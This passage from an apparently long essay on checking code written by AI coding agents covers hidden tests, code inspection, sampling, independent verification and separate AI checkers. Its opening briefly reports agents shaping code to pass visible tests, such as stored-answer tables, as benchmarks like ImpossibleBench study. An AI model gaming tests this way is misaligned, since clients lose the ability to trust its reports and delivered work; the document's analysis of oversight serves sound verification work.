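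People have shaped software to a known test. Volkswagen's engine software recognised the conditions of an official emissions test and ran the pollution controls fully only then. But that was a manufacturer deceiving regulators, and there seems to be no good evidence on how often software suppliers deceived their clients in a similar way. SpecBench and ImpossibleBench tested only AI systems, so they provide no human rate for comparison. Fixed prices gave suppliers a motive to write code just to pass the tests, but their programmers would have needed days to write a table of stored answers, and any of them could have told the client. An agent can write one in minutes. It was probably never entirely safe to assume that people had not shaped their code to the test, and a client cannot assume this of an agent for any test it can see.

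### What tests miss

Hidden tests still check only what the software does. Lu and colleagues give an example from a C++ project. The task was to send every warning message through one new function, which would add a prefix and print the message to the error stream, the channel programs use to report problems. When a warning had several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 consistently sent the first line through the function and the rest directly to the error stream.

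The two versions produced identical output, so no test of behaviour could have distinguished them. The maintainers, who decide which changes enter the project, would still have refused the change. If somebody later altered the function to write warnings to a file, the first line of each long message would go to the file and the rest would stay on the screen.

Clients had the same difficulty with human suppliers, as when six of them passed the same tests with very different code. Cognition, which sells a coding agent called Devin, made FrontierCode to measure what such tests leave out. More than 20 open-source developers each spent over 40 hours per task writing down what would make them accept or refuse a change to a project they maintain. Some criteria are tests, and others are questions of design or scope that an AI model grades against written instructions. A change scores zero if it fails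 any blocking criterion, and otherwise gets a weighted score for its remaining qualities, such as readability.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) has larger tasks than its predecessor and 43% more blocking criteria. Many of the added criteria concern thoroughness. A request might describe a bug in one part of the program when the same bug exists in a neighbouring part, and a good engineer would check there and fix both. An acceptance test based on the request would cover only the reported bug.

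Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% at the launch in October, and GPT-6 Astra 42.8%. In November Anthropic reported 49.1% for its new model in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). These are average scores, and an acceptable change can earn less than full marks, so the share of acceptable changes must be at least as high as the score. The standard is also demanding. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project merged, and Cognition says its checks frequently found subtle problems in the merged versions. Some code that people had already accepted would presumably have failed too. Even so, the best agents lose around half of the available marks on a standard that requires good code as well as working code, so a client has reason to read some of what it receives.

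### When nobody knows the right answer

All of these tests compare the software's output with a correct result, and for some software nobody has one. Suppose the insurer runs an experiment in which half of its new claimants, chosen at random, get text messages reminding them to send missing paperwork. It then asks an agent to write code that estimates how many days the reminders save. The insurer is running the experiment because nobody knows the answer, and faulty code can still print a plausible number.

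Some research code avoids the problem because it has a measurable goal such as speed. *FrontierCS 2* (Mang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of computer science research tasks, counts a run as a pass only if the agent's submission beats a human reference on every metric and every held-out workload. An estimate from an experiment has no reference to beat, but the insurer can create test data for which it knows the answer.

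The acceptance test generates 2,000 imaginary claims that take 40 days to settle on average, with a standard deviation of 12 days. It randomly assigns half of them to receive reminders and subtracts exactly three days from each of their settlement times. The agent's code should report a saving of about three days when run on this data. Chance differences between the two halves give the estimate a standard error of 12 × √(1/1,000 + 1/1,000), or about 0.54 days, so a single result between 1.9 and 4.1 days would be unremarkable.

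One run is therefore a weak test, so the insurer repeats it with 200 fresh sets of claims. The average of the 200 estimates should fall within about 0.08 days of the true value of three days. If the code also reports 95% confidence intervals, about 190 of them should contain the true value. The insurer then runs the code on 200 sets of claims with no planted effect. With the usual 5% threshold, the code should report a statistically significant saving or loss in about 10 of these runs. If it does so in 40, something is wrong.

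The made-up claims so far have all closed, but in the real experiment the insurer follows each claim for 50 days, and some are still open at the end. Code that silently drops open claims would therefore pass every check above. When the insurer adds the 50-day cut-off to its generator, about 20% of the claims without reminders are still open at the end, compared with 14% of those with reminders. Dropping them removes more slow claims from the group without reminders, which makes that group look faster than it was. The estimated saving falls from 3 days to about 1.85, which is plausible enough that only someone who knew the true answer was 3 would notice the fault.

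The agent must not know the planted effect, or it could try different methods until one produced that number. The insurer should choose the effect at random from a range that includes zero and negative values, and keep it secret. The insurer should also decide which complications the data will contain. If the same agent writes both the data generator and the analysis, it may assume in both that every claim has a closing date, and the test would not catch the error.

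A better version adds the effect to real records. The insurer takes claims from the year before the reminders began, splits them at random and subtracts three days from the claims in one half. Nobody in either half received a reminder, so any difference beyond chance is the one the insurer added. The duplicates, missing dates and odd cases are real. Because those claims have closed, the insurer can subtract the three days first and then hide everything that happened after day 50, which would also be unknown in the live experiment.

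For cases without an exact answer, Sion and April suggest simpler checks, which test relations that must hold whatever the answer is. Swapping the labels of the two groups should reverse the sign of the estimate, and converting days to hours should multiply it by 24. These checks take minutes and catch some blunders, but the code that dropped the open claims would pass both.

Planting an effect also shows only that the code can recover the kind of effect the insurer thought to plant. Suppose reminders speed up simple claims but delay complicated ones, because people hurry and send the wrong papers. An average saving of three days would then be accurate but would hide the delay, which the insurer most needs to know about. A test with a uniform three-day effect would not reveal this. Someone who handles claims might suspect it and ask for separate results for simple and complicated claims.

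## Reading the code: inspection and sampling

A programmer who read the reminder analysis line by line would probably notice that it dropped open claims, even if no test included an open claim. Inspection means finding defects by reading code rather than running it. It takes skilled people's time, and agents can write code much faster than anyone can read it.

### Fagan's procedure

Programmers have long held walk-throughs, informal meetings at which a programmer explains their code to colleagues. In the 1970s each group ran these meetings in its own way, and the results varied widely. *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (Fagan, 1976) set out a stricter procedure that IBM had been trying on various projects for three years.

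An inspection normally involves four people. The moderator, preferably a competent programmer from an unrelated project, runs it. The others are the person who designed the part of the program being inspected, the person who coded it and the person who will test it. Each of these three examines it from the standpoint of their own job.

Every participant first studies the material alone, at about 125 lines of code an hour. They also study a list of the errors that recent inspections found most often, with clues for recognising each kind, because people who are merely told to find errors often can't. At the meeting a reader, usually the coder, explains the program in their own words, covering every piece of logic and following every branch at least once. When someone spots an error, the moderator notes its type and severity, and the group moves on without working out a fix, since a team does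 best with one aim at a time. The group covers about 150 lines an hour and stops after two hours, when most teams start to find fewer errors.

The moderator reports the errors within a day, and the coder corrects them. In the follow-up, the moderator makes sure that every problem has a correction. If the corrections affect more than 5% of the material, the team inspects all of it again.

Fagan scored inspections by the share of a program's errors that they found, which can only be calculated after testing and use have revealed the rest. At the insurance company Aetna, inspections of the design and code of a 4,439-line program found 38 errors per thousand lines. Later testing found another eight per thousand, and the acceptance test and six months of use found none, so the inspections had caught 82% of the known errors. On an operating-system project, the figure was about two thirds.

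The method's advocate reported those successes and warned that they might not be representative. *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El-Emam and Laitenberger, 1999) cites a literature review that put the average at 57%. It also describes a controlled experiment by Porter and others in which two reviewers were significantly more effective than one, but four did little better than two.

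*The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality* (Kemerer and Paulk, 2009) reports that review speed also affected the share of defects found, even after allowing for the developers' ability. It analysed two sets of programs, one of 371 and one of 246, whose developers had reviewed their own work under a method called the Personal Software Process. At 200 lines an hour or less, reviews found more than half of the defects in code and nearly two thirds of those in designs. These developers were reading programs they had just written, so someone who has never seen an agent's code may need longer.

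Much of what inspectors find has nothing to do with failures. *Does the Modern Code Inspection Have Value?* (Siy and Votta, 2001) reports that later testing or use could not have uncovered 60% of the issues raised in an inspection experiment, because those issues had little or no connection with the program's visible behaviour. They included redundant code, poor documentation and breaches of coding standards, which make a program harder to understand and change. The warning messages that Claude Opus 4.8 sent by two different routes were a fault of this kind.

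Inspection also taught programmers within days which errors they were prone to, and they usually made fewer of them later in the same project. An agent may start its next task without that lesson unless somebody writes it down. *Teach Your Agents to Manage Up*, a blog post by a developer who works with many agents at once, suggests turning a review comment into an automatic check the second time a reviewer makes it.

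### How many readers 6,000 lines need

Suppose the insurer's agents write 6,000 lines a day. At 200 lines an hour, reading them takes 30 hours. Fagan advised no more than two two-hour sessions a day. If each person therefore reads for four hours a day, the insurer needs eight people who do little else. A full inspection takes far more staff time, because every member of the team both prepares for the meeting and attends it.

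| Way of reading | Lines per hour | Person-hours for 6,000 lines | People needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reader for each change | 200 | 30 | 8 |
| Fagan's team of four, operating-system code | 125 in preparation, 150 in the meeting | 352 | 44 |
| Fagan's team of four, business application | 709 in preparation, 539 in the meeting | 78 | 12 |

The figures for teams assume eight-hour days with at most four hours of meetings. The rates for business applications come from Aetna's program, whose inspectors read much faster than Kemerer and Paulk would recommend and still found most of the errors. Several inspectors reviewed the code together, and they had already inspected the design.

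At Aetna, inspecting the code clearly took less time than writing it. The two programmers spent 46.5 working days designing, coding and testing the program, including the inspection meetings. At the speeds in the table, four people would have needed about 58 hours to inspect the code, or roughly seven working days, which is less than a sixth of the total. Even with the inspections, the project took 25% less time than Aetna's estimating program had predicted.

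With coding agents, by contrast, reading the code costs more than generating it. Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-chat*, collected logs of almost 18,000 sessions in which open-source developers worked with coding agents. When the agent wrote virtually all of the code that the developer kept, the median cost in model fees was $2.71 per 100 lines, and the median session time was 10.7 minutes. Reading 100 lines at 200 an hour takes 30 minutes. If a reviewer costs $60 an hour, that is $30, about 11 times the model fees.

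So careful reading of agents' code doesn't meet the condition that checking takes less time than writing. Writing has become much faster, while reviewers read at the same speed as before. Someone who reads 200 lines an hour for four hours gets through 800 lines a day, while Aetna's programmers produced about 95 a day each. COBOL in 1975 is a poor guide to productivity today, but a client that insists on reading every line can probably still get software faster than when people wrote it. It can't accept code as fast as agents produce it.

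How much a client has to read also depends on how much the agent writes for a given job. Wang and colleagues found that agents' changes were consistently longer than the reference solutions in a standard collection of repair tasks. A client can save reading time by asking for smaller changes and sending back bloated ones before anyone studies them.

Fagan, like Boehm, estimated that late corrections cost far more than early ones, so inspection partly paid for itself. *Quality Is Free, Personal Reviews Improve Software Quality at No Cost* (2016), a study of data from courses in the Personal Software Process, likewise concluded that developers could review their own work at no net cost. That saving shrinks when an agent makes the corrections, so the stronger reason to read the code is the harm that a fault could do in use.

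### Reading a sample

A client that can't read every change has to choose which ones to read. Suppose agents submit 400 changes to the insurer in a month, eight of which contain a serious flaw, and the insurer has time to read 40. If it picks the 40 at random, the chance of picking none of the eight is (360/400) × (359/399) × … × (353/393), with one factor for each flawed change. The product is about 0.43, so the chance of picking at least one is about 57%.

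This calculation assumes that readers notice every flaw in the changes they read. If they notice only half, the chance of catching at least one drops to about 34%. A sample of 40 contains on average only 0.8 of the eight flawed changes, so more than seven go through unread even if the readers are perfect.

Reading more changes improves the odds only slowly. The insurer would have to read 124 changes for a 95% chance of including at least one flawed change. Finding all eight is much harder, because even if it read 360 of the 400, there would be a 57% chance that the 40 it skipped included at least one flawed change.

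Factories nevertheless accept goods based on small samples. A buyer of bolts might test 80 from each shipment and send the shipment back if more than two fail. Under that plan, a shipment with 1% bad bolts has about a 95% chance of being accepted, and one with 8% bad bolts has about a 4% chance. The buyer can choose the sample size and the permitted number of failures to balance the risk of rejecting a good shipment against the risk of accepting a bad one.

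Sampling works for bolts because they come off the same production line and are much alike, a bad one usually does limited damage, and the buyer mainly wants to know what proportion are bad. Code changes vary far more, from correcting a label to controlling who can open a medical report. Two changes that are harmless separately can also cause a failure together, and nobody would find it by reading either one alone.

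Reading a random sample can still help estimate the share of changes that are flawed. If 40 randomly chosen changes are all sound, the rule of three puts that share below about 7.5%. This is useful for comparing agents or noticing that one has got worse. But about 30 of 400 changes could still be flawed, and the insurer would not know which ones.

In *Sample-Driven Inspections*, Thelin, Petersson and Wohlin use a sample to decide which documents to inspect further. Reviewers first read a small part of every document, which may be code, a design or a specification. They scale up the number of faults found to estimate each document's total, then spend the rest of their time on the documents with the highest estimates.

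Their example has five design documents of about ten pages each, containing 5, 5, 10, 15 and 20 severe faults. The reviewers don't know these numbers. They read two pages of each and find 0, 1, 2, 1 and 3 faults, so they read the rest of the third and fifth documents. By then they have read 52% of the pages. The sampled pages contain 11 faults (a fifth of all 55) and the rest of the two chosen documents contains 24 (four fifths of 30), for a total of 35, or 64%.

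The gain over reading 52% of the pages at random is therefore 12 percentage points. It would have been larger if the sample had been more accurate for the document with 15 faults, where the reviewers found only one. The 64% figure counts all faults on the pages the reviewers read, including any they missed. Thelin and colleagues tested the method by computer simulation and found that it worked even when the samples were not very accurate. In a later version, Thelin, Ahrefors and colleagues used industrial data to validate their simulation.

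The method suits faults that cluster. If an agent has misunderstood how the insurer's payment module works, a few pages of that module will probably show some sign of it, which would justify reading the rest. The method is much less useful for finding a single wrong line in an otherwise carefully written file, because the sample is likely to miss that line and make the file look safe.

Another approach is to choose what to review by how much damage a mistake could do. *Teach Your Agents to Manage Up* recommends saving people's attention for decisions that are hard to reverse or that affect security, users or legal matters, and letting agents settle the rest. *Beyond Code Generation* (Bhati, 2026), a synthesis of research on agents in software development, similarly suggests that a high-risk change may need independent analysis, several kinds of test, review by the code's owner and a limited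 release, while a documentation change needs far less.

Suppose 60 of the insurer's 400 changes affect payments, permissions or personal data, and those 60 contain six of the eight serious flaws. A reviewer who checked those 60 would read the code containing all six, whereas a random sample of 60 changes would contain 1.2 serious flaws on average.

The result depends on who sorts the changes. If the agent rates the risk of its own work, a change it misunderstood may be classed as low-risk. A rule based on which files a change touches is cruder, but it doesn't rely on the agent's judgment. The blog post also recommends random audits of changes nobody would otherwise read. Twenty audits among the insurer's other 340 changes would have only about an 11% chance of including at least one of the two remaining flaws. The audits would be more useful for showing that the sorting rule is wrong, for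 instance if several of the 20 changes turned out to affect personal data.

### Estimating what two readers missed

After people read a change, the client still doesn't know how many defects they missed. Biologists face a similar problem when they estimate the size of an animal population. They catch, mark and release some animals, then count how many marked ones turn up in a later catch. Researchers first applied this method, called capture-recapture, to software inspection in 1992, according to the review *Capture recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*.

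Suppose Ana finds 12 defects in a large change, Ben finds 10 without seeing Ana's list, and six defects are on both lists. Ben found half of Ana's 12. If Ben finds about half of all defects, the 10 on Ben's list are half of about 20. In general, the estimated total is

*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*,

where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers that each reader found and *m* is the number they found in common. Here that gives 12 × 10 / 6 = 20. Ana and Ben found 16 different defects between them, so about four remain.

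With nine in common, the estimate would be 12 × 10 / 9, or about 13. Ana and Ben would have found 13 different defects, so almost none would seem to remain. That might be true, because two very thorough readers would produce nearly identical lists, but so would two readers who notice and overlook the same things.

The formula assumes that the readers work independently and that every defect is equally easy to find. If some defects are harder to find than others, the estimate can be far too low even when the readers work independently. Suppose a change contains 10 obvious defects and 20 subtle ones, and each reader finds 90% of the obvious ones and 10% of the subtle ones. Each would find about 11, with roughly eight in common. The estimated total would be under 15, so only about one defect would seem to remain when there were about 16.

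*Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* compared such estimates with data from real inspections. With fewer than four inspectors, no version of the method was accurate enough, and the estimates were substantially too low. El-Emam and Laitenberger were more favourable, but they judged the estimate by whether it leads to the right decision about inspecting again, which it can do even when the number is wrong. In their simulations, a version devised by the statistician Chapman did better than the usual practice of never inspecting again. Chapman's formula corrects for small numbers, but it doesn't protect the client from shared blind spots. Its estimate falls from about 19 defects to about 13 if Ana and Ben have nine defects in common instead of six.

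Since the method tends to underestimate how many defects remain, a client can use it cautiously. When two readers' lists of defects barely overlap, many defects probably remain and someone should read the change again. Almost complete overlap is a weaker reason to stop reading, particularly if both lists came from AI reviewers built on the same model.

### How people review agents' work

Fagan's inspectors met to find errors, whereas someone supervising a coding agent may mainly be trying to finish a task, and most of the code they see may be correct. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people check an agent's work in something closer to that situation. Each of 36 people with at least basic Python skills used a coding agent to write six short functions. Two functions were correct, two had a defect that made the supplied checks fail, and two had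 a silent defect, which broke a requirement but passed the checks. Participants could read, run and edit the code and question the agent, and they were warned in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality.

They repaired 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had results. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

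In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than run the required checks, but often the extra work could not have exposed the defect. In one task, the agent's code ignored refunds when it should have subtracted them. Neither rerunning the supplied example nor testing a cancelled charge revealed this. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would have, because the balance should have been zero. Of the 28 repairs, 26 followed a check aimed at a specific risk like this one, while vague requests for the agent to check its own work achieved little. In five other cases, participants produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it. Fagan's lists of common errors, with clues for spotting them, were meant to help with this kind of difficulty.

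Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they repaired the silent defect and 5.8 minutes where they did not. This fits Kemerer and Paulk's finding about speed, but the longer time includes making the repair, which weakens the evidence. Programming skill was associated with success. Beginners repaired 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

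After the first three tasks, the researchers showed participants how well their solutions had performed. The repair rate then rose from 28% to 51%. Participants targeted their checks better and understood the results better, though they did not check more often than before.

However, vigilance may fade quickly. Participants repaired 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and the tasks differed greatly in difficulty, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. Two thirds of the tasks in the experiment contained a defect. If the effect is real, it matters more in ordinary work, where a supervisor may have just accepted 30 good changes and had much longer to relax.

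### What happens in the field

Baumann and colleagues' logs record what developers do with agents' code outside a laboratory. In the first release of the data, which covered about 6,000 sessions in April 2026, only 44% of the code written by agents survived into users' commits, the versions saved to a project's history. That figure is often cited, but by September the data covered three times as many sessions and the share had risen to 59.4%.

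Both numbers count every line that an agent produced, including lines it later rewrote itself, so neither is an acceptance rate for finished work. Users deleted about 30% of the lines before committing. The researchers examined 100 of these deletions and found that in 92 the code had not reappeared in any form. The data leave out sessions whose output the user abandoned entirely, so the true share that survives is probably lower. The rise since April could reflect better agents, the addition of some 500 projects, or users becoming less strict.

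A line of code can survive without anyone having read it. In sessions where the agent wrote at least 99% of the committed code, 65% of its lines survived, compared with 56% where people and agents both contributed. Baumann and colleagues note that this could mean better code or less scrutiny. An automatic security scanner found 0.47 new vulnerabilities per thousand lines in commits written almost wholly by agents, 0.15 in joint commits and 0.12 in those that people wrote alone. This gives some reason to suspect less scrutiny, but the pattern might also come from a difference in the kinds of project that people hand over completely.

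Users stayed active even in sessions that they left almost entirely to the agent. Across all the Claude Code sessions, they interrupted the agent or objected to its work on about half of their turns. But many objections were reports that a feature didn't work, which a user can discover without opening the code. The share of sessions in which the agent wrote almost everything rose from under 20% in February to over 50% in recent months.

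Direct counts of changes that people merge without reading are hard to find, as are good measurements of the time reviewers spend on agents' code. Bhati reports that at Google, the author of an average change actively spends about 60 minutes on it between sending it for review and submitting it to the codebase. An agent could save much of the author's time by answering comments and making corrections itself, but the reviewer would still have to spend time on the change.

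Bhati also describes a study of more than 100,000 GitHub developers, in which Demirer, Musolff and Yang estimated that autonomous agents increased commits by 180% but releases by only 30%. Review is one possible bottleneck between commits and releases, along with testing, integration and users' limited demand for new versions.

### AI reviewers

When there are too few people to read the code, an obvious response is to have AI read it too. Google's AutoCommenter uses a language model to comment on departures from good coding practice, and tens of thousands of developers have had access to it. GitHub automatically scans agents' changes for known vulnerabilities, unsafe dependencies and exposed passwords before it finalises a pull request. According to Bhati, GitHub says these scans have already prevented hundreds of potential leaks and vulnerabilities in its own agent's work.

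These results show that automatic review is useful and that companies can run it on a large scale. They don't show what share of the defects it finds, because they count only the problems caught, not those missed. Fagan's measure would give that share. A client could run an AI reviewer on last year's changes, including those whose defects later came to light, and record how many of the defective changes and how many of the sound ones it flags. The model should be unlikely to have seen these changes or their later corrections in training.

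An AI reviewer doesn't need to be very accurate to help a client decide what to read. Suppose it flags 75% of changes with a serious flaw and 10% of sound ones. Of the insurer's 400 changes, it would flag six of the eight flawed ones and about 39 others. A person who read those 45 would see six serious flaws, compared with 0.9 on average in a random sample of the same size.

The other two would be among 355 changes that the AI reviewer had passed. Before the insurer had an AI reviewer, its staff might have opened some of those changes. Now they have a reason not to, and the flaws that remain there are the kind the AI reviewer is worst at detecting. The insurer should keep reading a few unflagged changes, chosen at random, and assign them to people who haven't seen the AI reviewer's comments.

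## Independent verification

A reader who hasn't seen another reviewer's comments has a little independence. Clients that can't tolerate a failure, such as space agencies and armed forces, go much further and pay a separate team to check the software while the supplier builds it. Engineers call this independent verification and validation, or IV&V. The team studies the specification, the design and the code, examines the supplier's tests or runs its own, and reports problems for the supplier to correct. The practice helps only if the separate team makes different mistakes from the supplier's team.

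### Three kinds of independence

IEEE Standard 1012, the engineering profession's standard for software verification and validation, divides independence into three kinds, as Arthur and Nance explain in *Verification and Validation Without Independence* (2000). Technical independence means that the checkers took no part in building the software and work out for themselves what it should do. Managerial independence means that an organisation separate from the developers and their managers runs the checking, chooses what to examine and how, and reports its findings without pressure from the developers. Financial independence means that the developers don't control the checkers' budget, so they can't cut it when a deadline approaches.

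Suppose the insurer's supplier asks two of its own testers, who have never worked on the claims system, to check it. They have some technical independence. But if the project manager can tell them to skip the permissions module and can move their hours to coding, they have neither managerial nor financial independence.

The National Research Council's *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993) describes four common arrangements.

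| Arrangement | Who employs the checkers | Whom they report to |
|---|---|---|
| Classical | The client or a second company | A part of the client's organisation that isn't directly involved in the development |
| Modified | A second company | The same organisation that directs the supplier |
| Internal | The supplier | Different managers from the developers' |
| Embedded | The supplier | The same managers as the developers |

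A programmer who reviews a colleague's change before it joins the main code is at best an embedded checker. The reviewer has the same manager and deadline as the author and probably attended the same meetings, so may share the author's misunderstanding of a requirement. Fagan's moderator, who came from an unrelated project, was slightly more independent.

The US Air Force told the National Research Council that the further a checking team is from the daily work, the longer its findings take to reach the developers.

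### Did separate teams improve the software?

The Software Engineering Laboratory at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center tried separate verification teams on two projects that began in 1979. Page's *Methodology Evaluation* compared these projects with two similar ones from the previous year that had no such team. All four produced ground software for satellites. The verification teams checked the requirements and design, ran their own system tests, and reported all the problems they found without fixing any themselves. Their work added 16–18% to the development effort.

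The share of reported errors that came from the requirements fell by 84–90%. The laboratory counted errors only from the start of coding, so this suggests that the checkers had cleared up most ambiguities before then. Little else improved. Design errors that affected several components were about as common as before, and the share of errors that surfaced after acceptance testing began fell only slightly. In operation, both systems had more errors per thousand lines than average for such software. They also cost about 85% more per line than the two earlier projects.

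That last figure depends partly on the choice of comparison. Development alone took 2.2 staff-months per thousand lines, and adding the checkers' time brings the total to about 2.6. Twelve similar projects averaged 1.7, so the increase over a typical project was closer to 50%. That is still a large increase for software that was no better in use.

*Adding Value to the Software Development Process* (1998), a Virginia Tech study, reported a much more favourable result. Two groups built software from the same requirements, but only one had a separate checking team. According to Arthur and Nance, that group caught errors a full phase earlier, spent half as much effort removing them, and produced a substantially more robust system. But with only one group in each condition, the better result could have come from better programmers. Statistical tests on the errors can't rule this out, because all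 the errors came from the same two groups.

The Space Shuttle offers a longer record but no comparison project. NASA added checkers from a separate company in 1988, and *Defect evolution in a product line environment* (Zelkowitz and Rus, 2004) examines the 777 issue reports those checkers had filed by mid-1999. The checkers rated 164 of the issues in the top three of five severity grades. Of these, 80 required a change to the software, and 13 of the 80 could have endangered a mission. Nine defects of the worst grade flew on software from before 1988, and one flew on later software, in code that never ran. The checking cost about 3% of the software budget.

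The fall from nine to one is weaker evidence than it looks, because NASA had changed much else by the time it resumed Shuttle flights in 1988 after the Challenger accident. Later releases also altered only about 6% of the core code on average, which left fewer places for new mistakes. The 80 issues are stronger evidence because the separate team raised each one as a specific problem, although the supplier's internal checkers might have found some of them eventually.

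Several differences could explain why the Goddard projects gained so little. They were small, and Page expected a separate team to pay for itself on projects of 10 to 12 staff-years, or 5 to 6 for flight software that had to be more reliable. The laboratory's projects averaged eight. The Shuttle's checkers, by contrast, could use what they learned about one release on the next. Goddard was also using the method for the first time, and Page admits to many mistakes. Its checkers came from another part of the developers' own contractor, while the Shuttle's came from a separate company. But with so few projects, nobody can tell which of these differences mattered, or whether chance explains the results.

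All three cases support having a separate team read the requirements. The Virginia Tech checkers found unclear statements before they could cause further errors, and the Shuttle's checkers found many problems by reading documents precisely. The Space Station team did similar work when it redrew the station's recovery rules as a logic table. Arthur and Nance cite an estimate that a separate team recovers 20–28% of its cost if it starts when coding does, and 92–180% if it starts with the requirements.

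### Separate programmers, shared mistakes

If two programs each fail on one input in a thousand, and their failures are unrelated, both will fail on only one input in a million. Some engineers therefore proposed N-version programming, which means writing several versions of a critical program, running them side by side and taking the majority answer. Its promised reliability depends on the versions' failures being unrelated.

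*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether programs written independently also fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program from the same specification without discussing it with one another. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. After passing 200 random acceptance tests, every version ran on the same million inputs.

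Six of the programs never failed, and the rest were right on more than 99% of the inputs. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, when chance would have produced about 127, according to the blog post *Reliability via N-version programming?* (Shape of Code, 2026). For example, a version from Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and a version from California failed on all of them. The Californian version failed on only 936 inputs in total, so if the failures had been unrelated, the expected overlap would have been 323 × 936 / 1,000,000, or about 0.3.

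In Knight and Leveson's experiment, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results in borderline cases because of rounding. More than one programmer forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification, which other researchers had already used and helped to debug. Some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so that programmers working independently make mistakes in the same places. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor differences in how the programmers worked would do little to prevent such shared failures.

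The programs were short, and most were written by people with little professional experience. A checking team doesn't write a second version, so the experiment doesn't measure how many faults such a team would miss. But checkers have to work out the right answer themselves, and they can make mistakes on the same difficult cases as the developers.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed the acceptance tests, and 27 of those never failed. Two or more versions failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected by chance. The most common mistake was again geometrical. Many programs calculated the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle containing them, and the two sometimes differ.

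Using a different company's agent helped only a little. Among pairs of versions that both failed at least once, 65% of pairs from the same agent system (34 of 52) failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 55% of pairs from different systems (87 of 158).

Taking the majority answer of three versions still reduced the average number of failures from 387 per million inputs to 131. However, one very poor version accounts for much of that improvement. Without it, the average single version would have failed about 173 times. Voting protected well against one bad version but much less against a mistake that several versions shared.

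So the condition that different parties make different mistakes holds only partly, for both people and agents. A second opinion is still worth having, but a client can't reliably estimate the chance that both parties fail by multiplying their small failure rates.

### A separate checker for an agent's work

Sion and April adapt the three kinds of independence to coding agents. For technical independence, the checker must not see the conversation, reasoning or tests of the agent that wrote the code, and it may use a different model. For managerial independence, the system that runs the writing agent must not start, configure or stop the checker. They replace financial independence with independence of incentives, which means the checker's objective must not depend on the writing agent's success. If a coding agent launches its own reviewer and can call another whenever the first objects, that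 reviewer has no managerial independence, even if it has a fresh context.

Their checker works in two phases. It first reads the specification without seeing the code and writes tests that nobody may alter afterwards. It then reads the code and looks for weaknesses in its own tests, for example by making small deliberate changes to the program and seeing whether any test fails. If none does, the checker can add a test that would. When it finds a fault, it gives the writing agent an input that produces the wrong result, but not the test itself. It doesn't provide a correction either, because a checker that repaired the code would become a second author with a reason to defend it.

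Sion and April tried this on three small services, one for documents and payments, one for room bookings and one for equipment loans, with five runs of each. Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote all 15 programs and its own tests for them. All the programs were correct, so the researchers used seeded faults, which are defects deliberately put into code to measure whether a check finds them. They ran each set of tests on 46 faulty versions of the services. Models from two other companies had devised 32 of the faults.

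| Who wrote the tests | Seeded faults detected |
|---|---|
| The agent that wrote the program | 85.1% |
| Same model, fresh context, first phase only | 90.6% |
| Same model, fresh context, second phase only | 93.7% |
| Same model, fresh context, both phases | 95.4% |
| Another provider's model, both phases | 85.1% |

The gain from a fresh context came from relatively few faults. The two-phase checker did better than the writing agent on 11 of the 46 faults, worse on one, and the same on the other 34. There was no difference between them on equipment loans.

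In a typical example, each payment request carries a label so that sending it twice doesn't charge the customer twice. The specification and the writing agent's code both tied the label to the customer, but the agent's tests never checked this. A seeded fault tied the label to the login session, so a customer who signed in again and retried could have paid twice. The agent's own tests missed that fault and a similar one in all five runs, while the two-phase checker caught them in 6 of 10 attempts.

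A checker that saw the code and specification together did slightly better at finding faults than one that saw only the specification, so hiding the code wasn't essential. But reading the specification first exposed gaps in it, raising at least one open question in 91% of runs. Some of these questions were about points the researchers had deliberately left undecided, such as whether an empty payment label was valid. This matches the older evidence that separate teams were most useful on requirements.

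### False alarms and a faulty harness

The better detection rate came with false alarms. If the client had blocked release whenever a test failed, the two-phase checker from the same model would have blocked a correct program in 14 of 15 runs. The harness, the software that ran the tests, caused most of the failures. It called every test without arguments, so any test that needed them crashed no matter which program it was testing. This defect accounted for 282 of the 323 tests that Sion and April had counted as invalid. A writing agent helped to expose it by rejecting the reported failures, explaining the error and leaving its code unchanged.

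When the researchers ran those tests properly, the same-model checker still blocked 8 of the 15 correct programs. Across the checkers, only 0.7–2.3% of the tests were truly wrong, but one wrong test is enough to block a release. Most of the wrong tests required behaviour that the specification had left open. Somebody at the client therefore has to settle disputes between the agents, and that person's time may cost more than the checker, which used about 126,000 tokens per run.

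GPT-5.5, the checker from the other provider, blocked no correct programs after the correction. It found fewer faults but also raised fewer false alarms, which the detection rates don't measure. Since every program was correct, the experiment couldn't measure how often either checker would stop a bad delivery.

We also can't tell from GPT-5.5's 85.1% whether a different model helps. Sion and April compared only one pair of models, so GPT-5.5 may have found fewer faults because it was less capable at this task or because it used only about 70,000 tokens per run. They also tested replacing the same-model checker with another model, whereas a client could use both. The same-model checker had missed so few faults that a second checker would have had little left to find.

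### Does the checker need to be a different model?

In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) tested combining reviews from two different models by planting 150 errors in 30 pieces of work generated by Claude Opus 4.6. A third of the pieces were code and the rest were tutorials and presentation scripts. Two reviews by fresh sessions of the same model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7%.

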